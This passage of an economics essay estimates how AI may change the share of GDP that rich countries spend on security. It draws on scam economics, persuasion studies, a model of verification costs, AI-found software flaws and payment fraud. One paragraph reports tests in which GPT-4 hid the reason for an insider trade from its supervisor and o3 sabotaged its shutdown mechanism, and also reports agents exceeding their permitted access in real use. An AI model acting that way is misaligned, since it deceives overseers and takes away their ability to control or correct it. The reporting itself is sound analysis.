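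The newest figures come from WODC (2025), the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry. It puts 2014 spending at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, close to the statistics office's total, so the two probably cover much the same things. Spending in 2024 was €1,200 per person. After inflation, it was 25% higher than in 2014, but its share of national product hardly changed.

These official statistics aren't exact. Statistics Netherlands' *Spending on security growing faster than GDP* (2010) put 2008 spending at €10.8 billion. The next year's release implied about €12 billion for the same year, an upward revision of 11%.

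### Adding ordinary theft and fraud

The Dutch total includes all activities aimed at crime, urban decay and nuisance, according to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament. WODC attributes 37% of the 2024 spending to property crimes, or about €8 billion (0.7% of national product).

A very different source gives a similar estimate. The 3.3% of the US labour force that Bowles and Jayadev classify as guards would cost somewhat under 2% of GDP, and 37% of that is also about 0.7% of GDP. The agreement is partly luck, since the US count leaves out equipment and the 37% comes from Dutch data. But both estimates suggest that ordinary protection of property costs a rich country well under 1% of its output.

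| Share of GDP | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online protection | 0.33% | 0.65% | 1.19% |
| Protection against ordinary theft and fraud | 0.35% | 0.70% | 1.00% |
| Total | 0.7% | 1.35% | 2.2% |

The low figure for ordinary protection is half the Dutch share, because poorer countries may spend less. The high figure also includes part of the 28% of Dutch spending that WODC doesn't assign to property, violent or public-order crime. Dividing that 28% proportionally among the three categories raises the property share to about half of the total, or 1% of national product.

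The two parts overlap because the Dutch account includes some business spending and the police investigate online fraud as well as burglary. Businesses paid for about 14% of Dutch security spending in 2014. Even if all of that also appeared in the online total, removing it would lower the middle figure only from 1.35% to about 1.25%. In an early Dutch account, 5% to 10% of spending was compensation, which is a transfer. Excluding it would lower the figure by another 0.05 percentage points or so.

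Security overhead, including ordinary policing, is therefore probably between 1% and 2% of GDP in a rich country. This is several times the cybersecurity industry's share and a small fraction of the guard labour totals. The split between the two parts of the overhead is less certain than their sum, because WODC changed how it assigns costs to crimes in 2025, which altered the proportions for every earlier year.

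### Better official statistics

American policymakers lack the basic data on losses they need to judge whether the overhead is worth paying. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how government auditors criticised the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy for having no measures of its results. The White House office responsible replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". A senior White House official said in 2023 that cybercrime would cost the world more than $23 trillion in 2027. Scott argues that if such numbers were right, extreme intervention would be all but necessary.

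Scott wants the government to measure harm, such as money lost and operations disrupted, instead of counting how many software flaws companies find or how many have adopted a recommended practice. He makes two proposals:

- Add consistent measures of damage to the incident reports that the law already requires, and make organisations update them as the costs become clearer. He names the reports that operators of critical infrastructure must make under a 2022 law, and the disclosures that listed companies make to the financial regulator.
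- Give one federal body the job of collecting, analysing and publishing the results, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for prices and unemployment.

The first proposal would cost little because the reporting systems already exist, and updating the reports would help with ransomware, where costs may keep growing for months. But the reports would miss most small businesses and nearly all households, which suffer a large part of the losses from fraud, so they would be a poor basis for a national total unless someone estimated those missing losses.

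According to Lukosiute and colleagues, Congress passed the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act of 2022 partly because there was no agreed definition of cybercrime. The law led to the National Academies' classification, which Lukosiute and colleagues use in their own estimate. It also requires the Justice Department to add cybercrime to its national crime reporting system and its victimisation survey. A regular survey of randomly chosen households would reach the victims that Scott's incident reports leave out.

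Neither the law nor Scott's proposals would measure spending on protection. Scott asks whether preventing incidents costs less than the incidents do, and answering that requires figures for both. One Canadian survey already collects both from businesses. The cheapest way to improve the economy-wide estimate would be for other countries to copy its questions, extend them to government bodies and banks' compliance departments, and ask households how long they spend on security.

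## The case that AI will raise the overhead

AI makes it cheaper to write a convincing message, forge a document or produce a plausible piece of work. The cost of checking whether these are genuine may fall more slowly. If so, a rich country that now spends 1% to 2% of its output on protection would have to spend more or accept more theft and error.

### When a scam pays

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the arithmetic from the scammer's side. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, divides the population into people who will eventually pay and people who won't. The scammer can't be sure who is who until he tries, and every attempt costs him something. Approaching everyone is profitable if:

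**share of people who will pay > cost per attempt ÷ amount each victim pays**

In Herley's notation this is d > C/(G + C), where d is the share of people who fall for the scam, C is the cost of an attempt, and G is the scammer's gain after subtracting that cost. The victim therefore pays G + C. If victims pay $2,000 and an attempt costs $20, the scam is profitable only if more than 1% of people fall for it. If an attempt costs $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one person in 10,000.

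The first scam email is almost free to send. Most of the work is in writing back to everyone who replies, sometimes for weeks, and many of them drop out before paying. Herley uses this to explain why so many scam emails told an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria, which put off sceptical people who would have wasted the scammer's time. On one website that collected scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

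Labour limits human-run scams more than the number of replies does, according to Schneier on Security's *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). A scammer whose software writes the replies therefore has less reason to put off sceptical people. The software developer Manish Goregaokar concludes that people who thought themselves too clever for the Nigerian scam should now expect more convincing ones, in the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*.

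In practice, scammers approach the most likely victims first and stop when further attempts would cost more than they bring in. Herley gives an example in which 1% of people would pay, each victim pays ten times the cost of an attempt, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who is susceptible. The table compares this with the same scam when each attempt costs a tenth as much.

| | Original cost | One-tenth of the cost |
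|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people approached | 34% | 82% |
| Other people approached | 1.3% | 18% |
| Victims, as a share of the population | 0.34% | 0.82% |
| Everyone approached, as a share of the population | 1.6% | 19% |

The number of victims rises 2.4 times, but the number of people approached rises more than 11 times. The second increase matters for security overhead because everyone a scammer approaches has to work out whether the message is genuine, and their bank may have to as well.

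Cheaper attempts also make scamming less risky for the scammer. In Herley's example, a scammer with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a first victim. At $0.20 per attempt, the same $10,000 pays for 50,000 attempts, which would yield about 50 victims.

Small groups of victims would also lose some of their protection. If the susceptible people in Herley's example fell into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different scam, scammers would approach only 2% of them instead of 34%. Victims of each scam would be so rare that only the most likely targets in each group would be worth the effort. Cutting the cost of an attempt by a factor of about 20 would cancel this effect, so a scam written for, say, retired dentists who collect stamps could be worth running.

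### Whether AI can do the persuading

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It compared an AI model with 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

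The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6p. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages.

The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. In experiments on political opinions, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly failed to spot the false ones. This is worrying because scammers have no reason to stick to true claims.

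But giving a few pence to a real charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger, and the participants had signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Scams that build trust over weeks need a lasting effect, unlike those that need only one payment.

The closest evidence on longer scams is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which studied "romance-baiting", in which a scammer builds a friendship or love affair by text before suggesting a fake investment. For a week, 22 participants chatted with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

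Criminals already use these tools. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to run several kinds of scam at once. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers, and they generated images of forged passports and legal notices. The account shows one group switching between roles that would once have needed different skills, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT increased the network's income.

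### The limits on stolen money

Persuading the victim is only part of the work. Herley points out that criminals steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage "mules", people who move the money on. An attack fails if the criminal has a password but can't transfer the money irreversibly.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, and mapped the staff of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87% of the division did the scripted work of finding victims and gaining their trust, which AI could take over. The other 13% managed the operation, talked victims into the fake investments, laundered the proceeds or ran the technology. If AI produced ten times as many trusting victims, the capacity of this group would limit how many could be defrauded.

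Laundering may not limit scammers much. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion of stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Competition is a second limit, because other scammers can buy the same software and approach the same people, some of whom will have already lost their savings or learned to be suspicious. The share of people who will pay then falls along with the cost of trying, and in Herley's formula a lower share reduces scammers' profits.

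Both limits apply mainly to direct losses, which aren't part of security overhead. Spending on protection depends more on the number of attempts, which is why preventing spam cost far more than spammers earned. Even if scammers can launder only a fixed amount, they still have a reason to approach many more people to find the richest victims.

The cost could grow if security takes more of users' time. One extra minute a day of security steps for everyone who works at a computer would cost about $60 billion a year, or 0.05% of world GDP. Ten extra minutes would cost about 0.5%, raising the middle estimate for online protection from 0.65% of GDP to 1.15%. Ten minutes is a lot, and nobody has shown that AI scams will require it. Software may also do much of the checking, and defenders can use AI to investigate scams. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes one such system, which replies to scammers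 automatically and collects the conversations.

### A model in which checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), economists at MIT, Washington University and UCLA, extend the argument from scams to all the work that AI does. Their paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compares two costs for every task in the economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

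The cost to automate is what it costs to have AI do the task. It falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what it costs a person to establish that the result is right:

**cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience**

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show. Code that won't compile fails in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to become apparent. Experience helps because an expert can often recognise a bad result without waiting.

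Suppose a checker earns $100 an hour, feedback takes 10 hours and her experience scores 5 on some scale. Checking costs $200, which is her wage times the feedback hours, divided by her experience score. If the company will pay up to $300 for checking, it pays her. If it replaces her with someone who earns the same wage but has half the experience, checking costs $400 and the company stops checking.

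A company automates a task when AI costs less than the worker's wage, and checks the result when checking costs less than the company's "verification budget". These two tests divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

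Catalini and colleagues define the "Measurability Gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In an economy with ten equal tasks, of which people can afford to check six, the gap is minus 0.2 if AI can do four cheaply. If AI becomes able to do all ten cheaply while checking stays the same, the gap rises to 0.4, and AI does four tasks that nobody checks.

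Their main result is that the gap tends to widen. With enough computing power, AI can do every task cheaply, but the amount people can check depends on their experience, which takes years to build. Catalini and colleagues expect that experience to shrink for two reasons. First, junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer future experts. They cite a finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Second, when experts correct an AI's work, their corrections become training data that help AI replace them.

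### The Hollow Economy

Unchecked work does harm only when it is wrong, or when the AI has pursued something other than what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues write the harm as:

**harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work**

Alignment is the degree to which AI does what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI does 1,000 hours of work with an alignment of 0.9 and people check 60% of it, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 hours' worth. Ten times as much AI work causes ten times the harm unless alignment improves or people check a larger share. In the model, alignment also declines when the gap is positive and people spend too little time on oversight.

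If this continues, the result is what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows rapidly but much of it is worthless or harmful. Companies have an incentive to keep using unchecked AI because each gets the savings while customers and other companies bear part of the damage. MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, gives software as an example. AI systems now produce more code than people can review, and companies often release it anyway.

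The Hollow Economy spends too little on checking, so its security overhead could look low while the damage builds up. The overhead rises if society avoids this outcome. Catalini and colleagues recommend better monitoring tools, simulated practice for junior staff, and liability for harm done by a company's AI, which would give companies a reason to check more. If the paper is right, the economy either spends money on checking or suffers the damage from undetected errors, but the model doesn't quantify either.

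The model isn't calibrated to data and takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so we can't use it to estimate whether the gap in 2030 will be 5% of tasks or 50%. The direction of the result also depends on the assumption that people's ability to check grows slowly.

### Whether machines can do the checking

The obvious objection is that AI can check work too. Catalini and colleagues partly avoid it through their definition of checking. When a check becomes automatic, such as a test that a program must pass, they count it as ordinary work that AI can do. Human checking then stays scarce because their definition covers only the checks that machines can't do.

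They also consider having one AI system review another. This lowers the cost of checking, but they argue the two systems will share blind spots, so the reviewer will miss the errors that matter most. They model this as a penalty that makes alignment decline much faster, and they assume the penalty is large. If the two systems made independent mistakes, AI review would mostly be a cheap way to check more work. They also accept that some results, including mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold, are much easier to check than to produce.

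*The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated companies, gives some idea of how much checking these tools need now. It measured how much of a tool's output a person had to review to keep errors below a set limit.

| Type of tool | Output a person must review |
|---|---|
| Gives answers only | 100% |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% |
| Also checks its own work | 44% |

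If a tool doesn't indicate how confident it is, reviewers have no basis for skipping anything. Citations and confidence ratings halved the review work, and the tool stayed within the error limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Self-checking reduced review by only another five percentage points, took 2.3 times as long and was the only method that broke the error limit. This supports Catalini and colleagues' doubts about AI that checks itself. But fairly simple features halved the review work, which suggests that the cost to verify can fall quickly, at least at first.

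Economists also disagree about whether companies will spend too little on checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models business owners who choose how much AI to buy and how much to spend on verification, such as hidden tests that catch code which only appears to work. For a fixed amount of AI, owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, and they may buy slightly too much when no risk affects many companies at once. But society gains if they move a little money from buying AI to verifying it. So the case for more checking doesn't rest only on Catalini and colleagues' assumptions, though neither model measures how much more is worthwhile.

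### Quality control is not security

Most checking of AI work is quality control and has nothing to do with theft. A lawyer reads an AI-drafted contract for mistakes, as she would a trainee's draft. Counting her time as security overhead would repeat the problem with guard labour, a category in which supervisors far outnumbered guards.

Counting all checking of AI's work as security, rather than only the checking meant to catch fraud, tampering and intrusion, can raise the estimate tenfold. Suppose people who work at computers come to spend 5% of their time, or 24 minutes a day, checking what AI has done. Their wages are about $30 trillion a year, so this would cost $1.5 trillion, or 1.25% of world GDP. If a tenth of the checking is for security, it would add about 0.13% of GDP to security overhead. Both the 5% and the tenth are guesses.

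Security work is sometimes hard to separate from ordinary checking. A reviewer who asks whether an invoice is correct may also discover that it is fake. Identity checks are more clearly security work. The Cambodian network's forged passports give banks a reason to trust a photograph of a document less and to ask for something harder to fake, such as a live video or a branch visit. That extra work is overhead even when the customer is honest.

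### AI agents with access to accounts

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people, such as booking travel, answering email or paying bills. They need access to accounts to do this, which gives thieves something new to attack. If a company lets an agent pay its invoices, a thief who sends a fake invoice has to fool only the software, and if thousands of companies use the same agent, the same trick may work on all of them. Herley found that variety among victims protects them, and widespread use of a few AI models would remove some of that variety.

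An agent can also misbehave when no thief is involved. Catalini and colleagues describe two sets of tests. In 2023, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares in a simulation, and it made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, but in 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases of its agents exceeding their permitted access in real use.

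Companies therefore need to limit what an agent can do, record what it did and require a person to approve the riskiest actions. When an agent asks for a payment, the bank must also establish whether the customer authorised it, whether the agent misunderstood and whether someone else has taken control of the agent. Catalini and colleagues suggest tamper-proof records and digital signatures that show which model acted, with which data and on whose authority. These would make each check cheaper, but building and maintaining the system would also cost money.

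Restrictions on agents are also one of the main defences against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive AI still has to get past logins and identity checks to reach its target. They expect online services to add more of these barriers as AI improves. The barriers may keep the amount stolen low, but they are part of security overhead.

Some of the cost of guarding AI agents replaces the cost of guarding people. Clerks who pay invoices can steal too, and companies already spend money on audits and on rules that require two people to approve a payment. A company that replaces ten clerks with one agent no longer has to guard against those clerks. The agent's records may also be more complete than a clerk's, which would make audits cheaper. The increase in overhead is the cost of guarding agents minus the cost of guarding the people they replace, and nobody appears to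 have measured it.

Spending on products that protect AI systems is still small. Gartner forecasts almost $4.8 billion for 2027, about 0.004% of world GDP, but this leaves out the wages of the people who supervise agents. If everyone who works at a computer spent one minute a day approving an agent's payments and requests for access, that time would cost about $60 billion a year, more than 12 times Gartner's forecast.

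## The case that AI will lower the overhead

AI also makes protection cheaper. Software developers can use it to search their own code for flaws before an attacker does, and banks can use it to check payments with less staff time. If those savings exceed the cost of extra scams and of guarding AI agents, security will take a smaller share of output.

### Why software could become safer

A developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it, while attackers don't yet have a copy. Fixing a flaw protects every user, and an attacker who was relying on it has to find another.

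The long-run effect depends on how many flaws developers add and how many they remove. In a simple model, the number of serious flaws in a program settles at:

**flaws in the program = new flaws added per year ÷ share of existing flaws repaired per year**

Suppose a program's developers add 50 serious flaws a year and repair 5% of the existing ones. The number of unrepaired flaws settles at 1,000, because 5% of 1,000 is 50. If AI lets the developers repair 50% a year, the number falls to 100, and the companies that use the program could eventually spend less on watching for break-ins and cleaning up after them.

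The gain disappears if AI-written code also adds ten times as many flaws. It shrinks if developers find flaws faster but can't repair them faster. Repairing a flaw does little good unless attackers would have found it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free usage, so that they could repair their systems before other companies built similar models.

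The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have repaired both.

Anthropic reported that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used the newer model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and the model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found there were serious.

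Anthropic sells the model, but six outside security firms did most of the checking. With a little help from Anthropic, they assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to break in. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months). A separate UK government test, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

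Epoch was less sure how much newer models help in finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 monthly average, and 262% more in May. But they were also spending far more on the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms.

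A model that is much better at exploiting flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. If it can build a working attack, the flaw is real, so the maintainer doesn't waste time on a false alarm. Epoch thinks the practical benefit to defenders probably comes mostly from fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter. It also warns that if such models were widely available, companies would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

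### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz found both flaws independently a few weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models.

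If two teams can find the same flaws within weeks of each other, criminals with similar tools probably can too, so the fixes removed flaws that attackers would have used. A few attackers had already used them. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

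Whittaker also writes that researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers did not fix them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that a small group of maintainers knew about the bugs. AI seems to have helped by showing that an attacker could use them, which is the skill where Epoch found the clearest improvement. Calif used only models that anyone could buy, and said its own knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model.

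The mass break-ins that many people expected did not follow. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October, despite millions of attempts. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that one researcher had set up to be easy targets, but no known break-in at a real organisation.

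Soon afterwards, on 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to take over 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had entered a network linked to the US government. In early November Kaspersky (2026) counted nearly 30 million servers that still lacked the update, and urged everyone in *PHP2Shell* to install a second round of fixes. In December the security industry was still arguing about whether it had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) took up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

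Whittaker credits the quiet outcome partly to planning, since the largest web hosts received the fixes before the public did, and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits has built an attack that its chief executive says works reliably on ordinary servers. The firm has not published the attack.

The episode was still expensive. Cybersecurity agencies in Britain and the EU advised organisations to take systems offline before the fixes were ready, and Japanese banks did so. Staff time spent on emergency updates counts as security overhead whether or not an attack would have succeeded.

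### Finding flaws is now easier than repairing them

OpenAI writes in *Daybreak*, the page on its cyber defence programme, "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had repaired 75 (14%). A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

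In the simple model above, if developers find 50% of flaws a year but repair only 14% of those, they repair 7% a year, and the number of flaws settles at about 700 instead of 100. The true repair rate will probably be higher than 14%, because most of the reports were only weeks old. Companies also repair their own code faster than volunteers do. Anthropic's customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

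More money for maintainers would help. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's upkeep, is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors, according to Whittaker. It won a grant for security work in May, five months before the emergency (PHP Foundation, 2026). Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme behind the PHP audit, has engineers check each finding and help write the repair, to reduce the work left for maintainers.

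A fix also has to reach the machines that need it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency fix on 17 July 2026, and attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. Few website owners could have read the announcement and acted on it in that time.

Most site owners didn't have to install the update themselves, because WordPress forced it onto sites automatically. Wordfence, which sells protection for WordPress sites, reports in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) that its firewall blocked over 11 million attempts, but it expects that most sites were no longer vulnerable. Automatic updates are cheap, and they may reduce overhead more than a better way of finding flaws would.

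Many systems can't use updates. According to Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, PHP's developers assume that a site is moving up from the version just before, so a site several versions behind may stop working when its owner updates it. Nearly 7.5 million WordPress sites also use plugins, add-ons by other programmers that an update can break. Some hospital scanners and factory controllers no longer get updates because the manufacturer has stopped issuing them or gone out of business. Owners have to replace these machines or isolate them from the network, and AI does little to reduce the cost of a new scanner.

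Hurried updates can break working systems. A series of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, the Associated Press reported that month. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Only that outage has a known link to patching, which is too little evidence to say whether faster updates cost more than they save.

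Cryptography is harder to repair than ordinary software, because a weakness may lie in the mathematics as well as in one company's code. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the code of wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website, and an update has fixed it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had also found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, in 60 hours of work that cost about $100,000.

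HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which cost very little because nobody was using it yet. Finding the weakness ten years later would have meant replacing HAWK in every product that relied on it. AI-assisted researchers at Google DeepMind have since found weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old type of encryption key, and the owners of systems that still use it will have to pay to replace it. So AI may add to the cost of replacing old cryptography for some years while making new designs safer.

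### Who gets the tools

Project Glasswing started with the largest technology companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes it as limiting the model to a few major firms. The programme's defenders can reply that fixes to Apple's or Microsoft's products protect hundreds of millions of people who never use the model. A village clinic, for example, benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, if it installs the update.

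Access has widened since then. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and since October security professionals elsewhere have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidising access for defenders with few resources, according to Constantin.

Free access solves only part of the problem for a small organisation. A clinic with no security staff has nobody to run the tool, understand its findings and fix the clinic's network. A similar gap exists between countries. India spends less than a third as much of its GDP on security products and services as Australia does, so Indian organisations probably have fewer specialists to use the tools.

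Uneven access also affects the total overhead. If large companies become hard to attack, criminals have more reason to attack small ones, which can't spread the cost of protection over as many customers. A hospital that can't afford an expert may end up paying consultants to rebuild its systems after an attack.

### What chip cards did to fraud

Payment cards are a useful precedent, because banks replaced a weak technology with a much stronger one and kept records of fraud throughout. The data on an old card's magnetic stripe never changed, so a thief who copied it had a working card. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card and uses it to produce a new code for each payment, so a copied code can't be used for the next purchase.

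Britain moved to chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. The British card industry's figures show what happened to fraud on British cards:

| Type of fraud (£ million) | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards, including in the post | 187 | 64 | 61 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Payments without the card, mostly online and by phone | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| Accounts opened or taken over with a stolen identity | 37 | 47 | 23 |
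| **Total** | **505** | **610** | **341** |

Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell by two-thirds in four years, because a thief now needed the PIN. But total fraud rose by a fifth, as criminals moved to online and telephone payments, where the chip gave no protection. Counterfeiting rose too, because cards still had a stripe for use abroad, and thieves could copy it and use the copies in countries whose shops had no chip readers. It fell sharply only after more countries adopted chips and banks became better at spotting unusual payments.

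Over a longer period, spending on cards grew faster than fraud. According to the banking trade body UK Finance, fraud losses fell from 12.4p per £100 spent on British cards in 2008 to 8.4p in 2018, although total losses rose from £610 million to £671 million. Anderson and most of his colleagues found the same pattern across several countries when they repeated their 2012 review in 2019.

This is good evidence that better technology can reduce the rate of theft for a long time. It is weaker evidence about overhead, because fraud losses are transfers and the figures leave out what banks and shops paid for chips, card readers and fraud teams. Chips also have a simpler job than AI will have, since they close off one method of theft, while AI has to deal with criminals who can change their methods every week.

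### Screening payments with AI

Banks use software to score how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, then hold or refuse the riskiest. Honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so most of the cost of screening comes from false alarms.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a bank's software catches 80 of them but also stops 1% of honest payments. That is about 1,000 honest payments stopped, or about 12 for every fraud caught. Each one may mean a phone call, an annoyed customer and a few minutes of a fraud analyst's time. If a better model caught the same fraud but stopped only 0.2% of honest payments, the bank would have about 200 false alarms to deal with, a fifth as many. Merchants would also refuse fewer good orders.

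More data should make the screening better. One bank sees only its own customers, while a thief may move money through accounts at five banks within an hour. In *Project Hertha* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the Bank of England tested AI on simulated payments across a whole payment system. With the AI's results, banks found 12% more criminal accounts than they would have found alone, and did 26% better on types of crime that were new to the software. The gains are moderate and come from a simulation, but neither institution has a product to sell.

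Results from real banks are harder to interpret. UK Finance says its members stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024 and lost £722 million, compared with £1.25 billion stopped and £709 million lost in 2023. Attempted theft therefore grew by about 11% and losses by only 2%, which is consistent with better screening. However, the banks estimate the stopped amounts themselves, and the figures don't separate AI from older methods.

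Those figures also leave out the £451 million that customers lost in 2024 when criminals tricked them into making payments themselves. This kind of fraud is harder for software to detect, because the real customer is using her own phone and password. If AI is as persuasive in scams as it was in the fundraising experiment, more fraud will probably take this form. Banks can still look for other signs, such as a large first payment to a new account. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

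### How far the overhead could fall

Online protection costs an estimated 0.65% of world GDP. If AI halved the cost of in-house security staff, financial compliance, payment-fraud prevention and the paid time that workers spend on security steps, and all other costs stayed the same, the saving would be about $250 billion a year and the total would fall to about 0.45% of GDP. Halving is only an assumption, and a very optimistic one for the next few years.

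Safer software would contribute less to this than the attention given to Mythos Preview suggests. Some of the largest items, including compliance and users' time, depend on establishing who people are, which is necessary even if the software has no flaws. More than $100 billion of the $250 billion would come from compliance. Banks do compliance checks because the law requires them, so AI can save that money only if regulators accept automated checks.

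## Does cheaper protection mean less spending on it?

The $250 billion saving depends on AI halving the cost of some kinds of protection and companies not buying more protection as a result. But people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, sometimes so much more that their total spending rises.

### How buyers respond to a lower price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

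**new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)**

If the price of protection halves, the effect on spending is:

| Elasticity | Amount bought, compared with before | Spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
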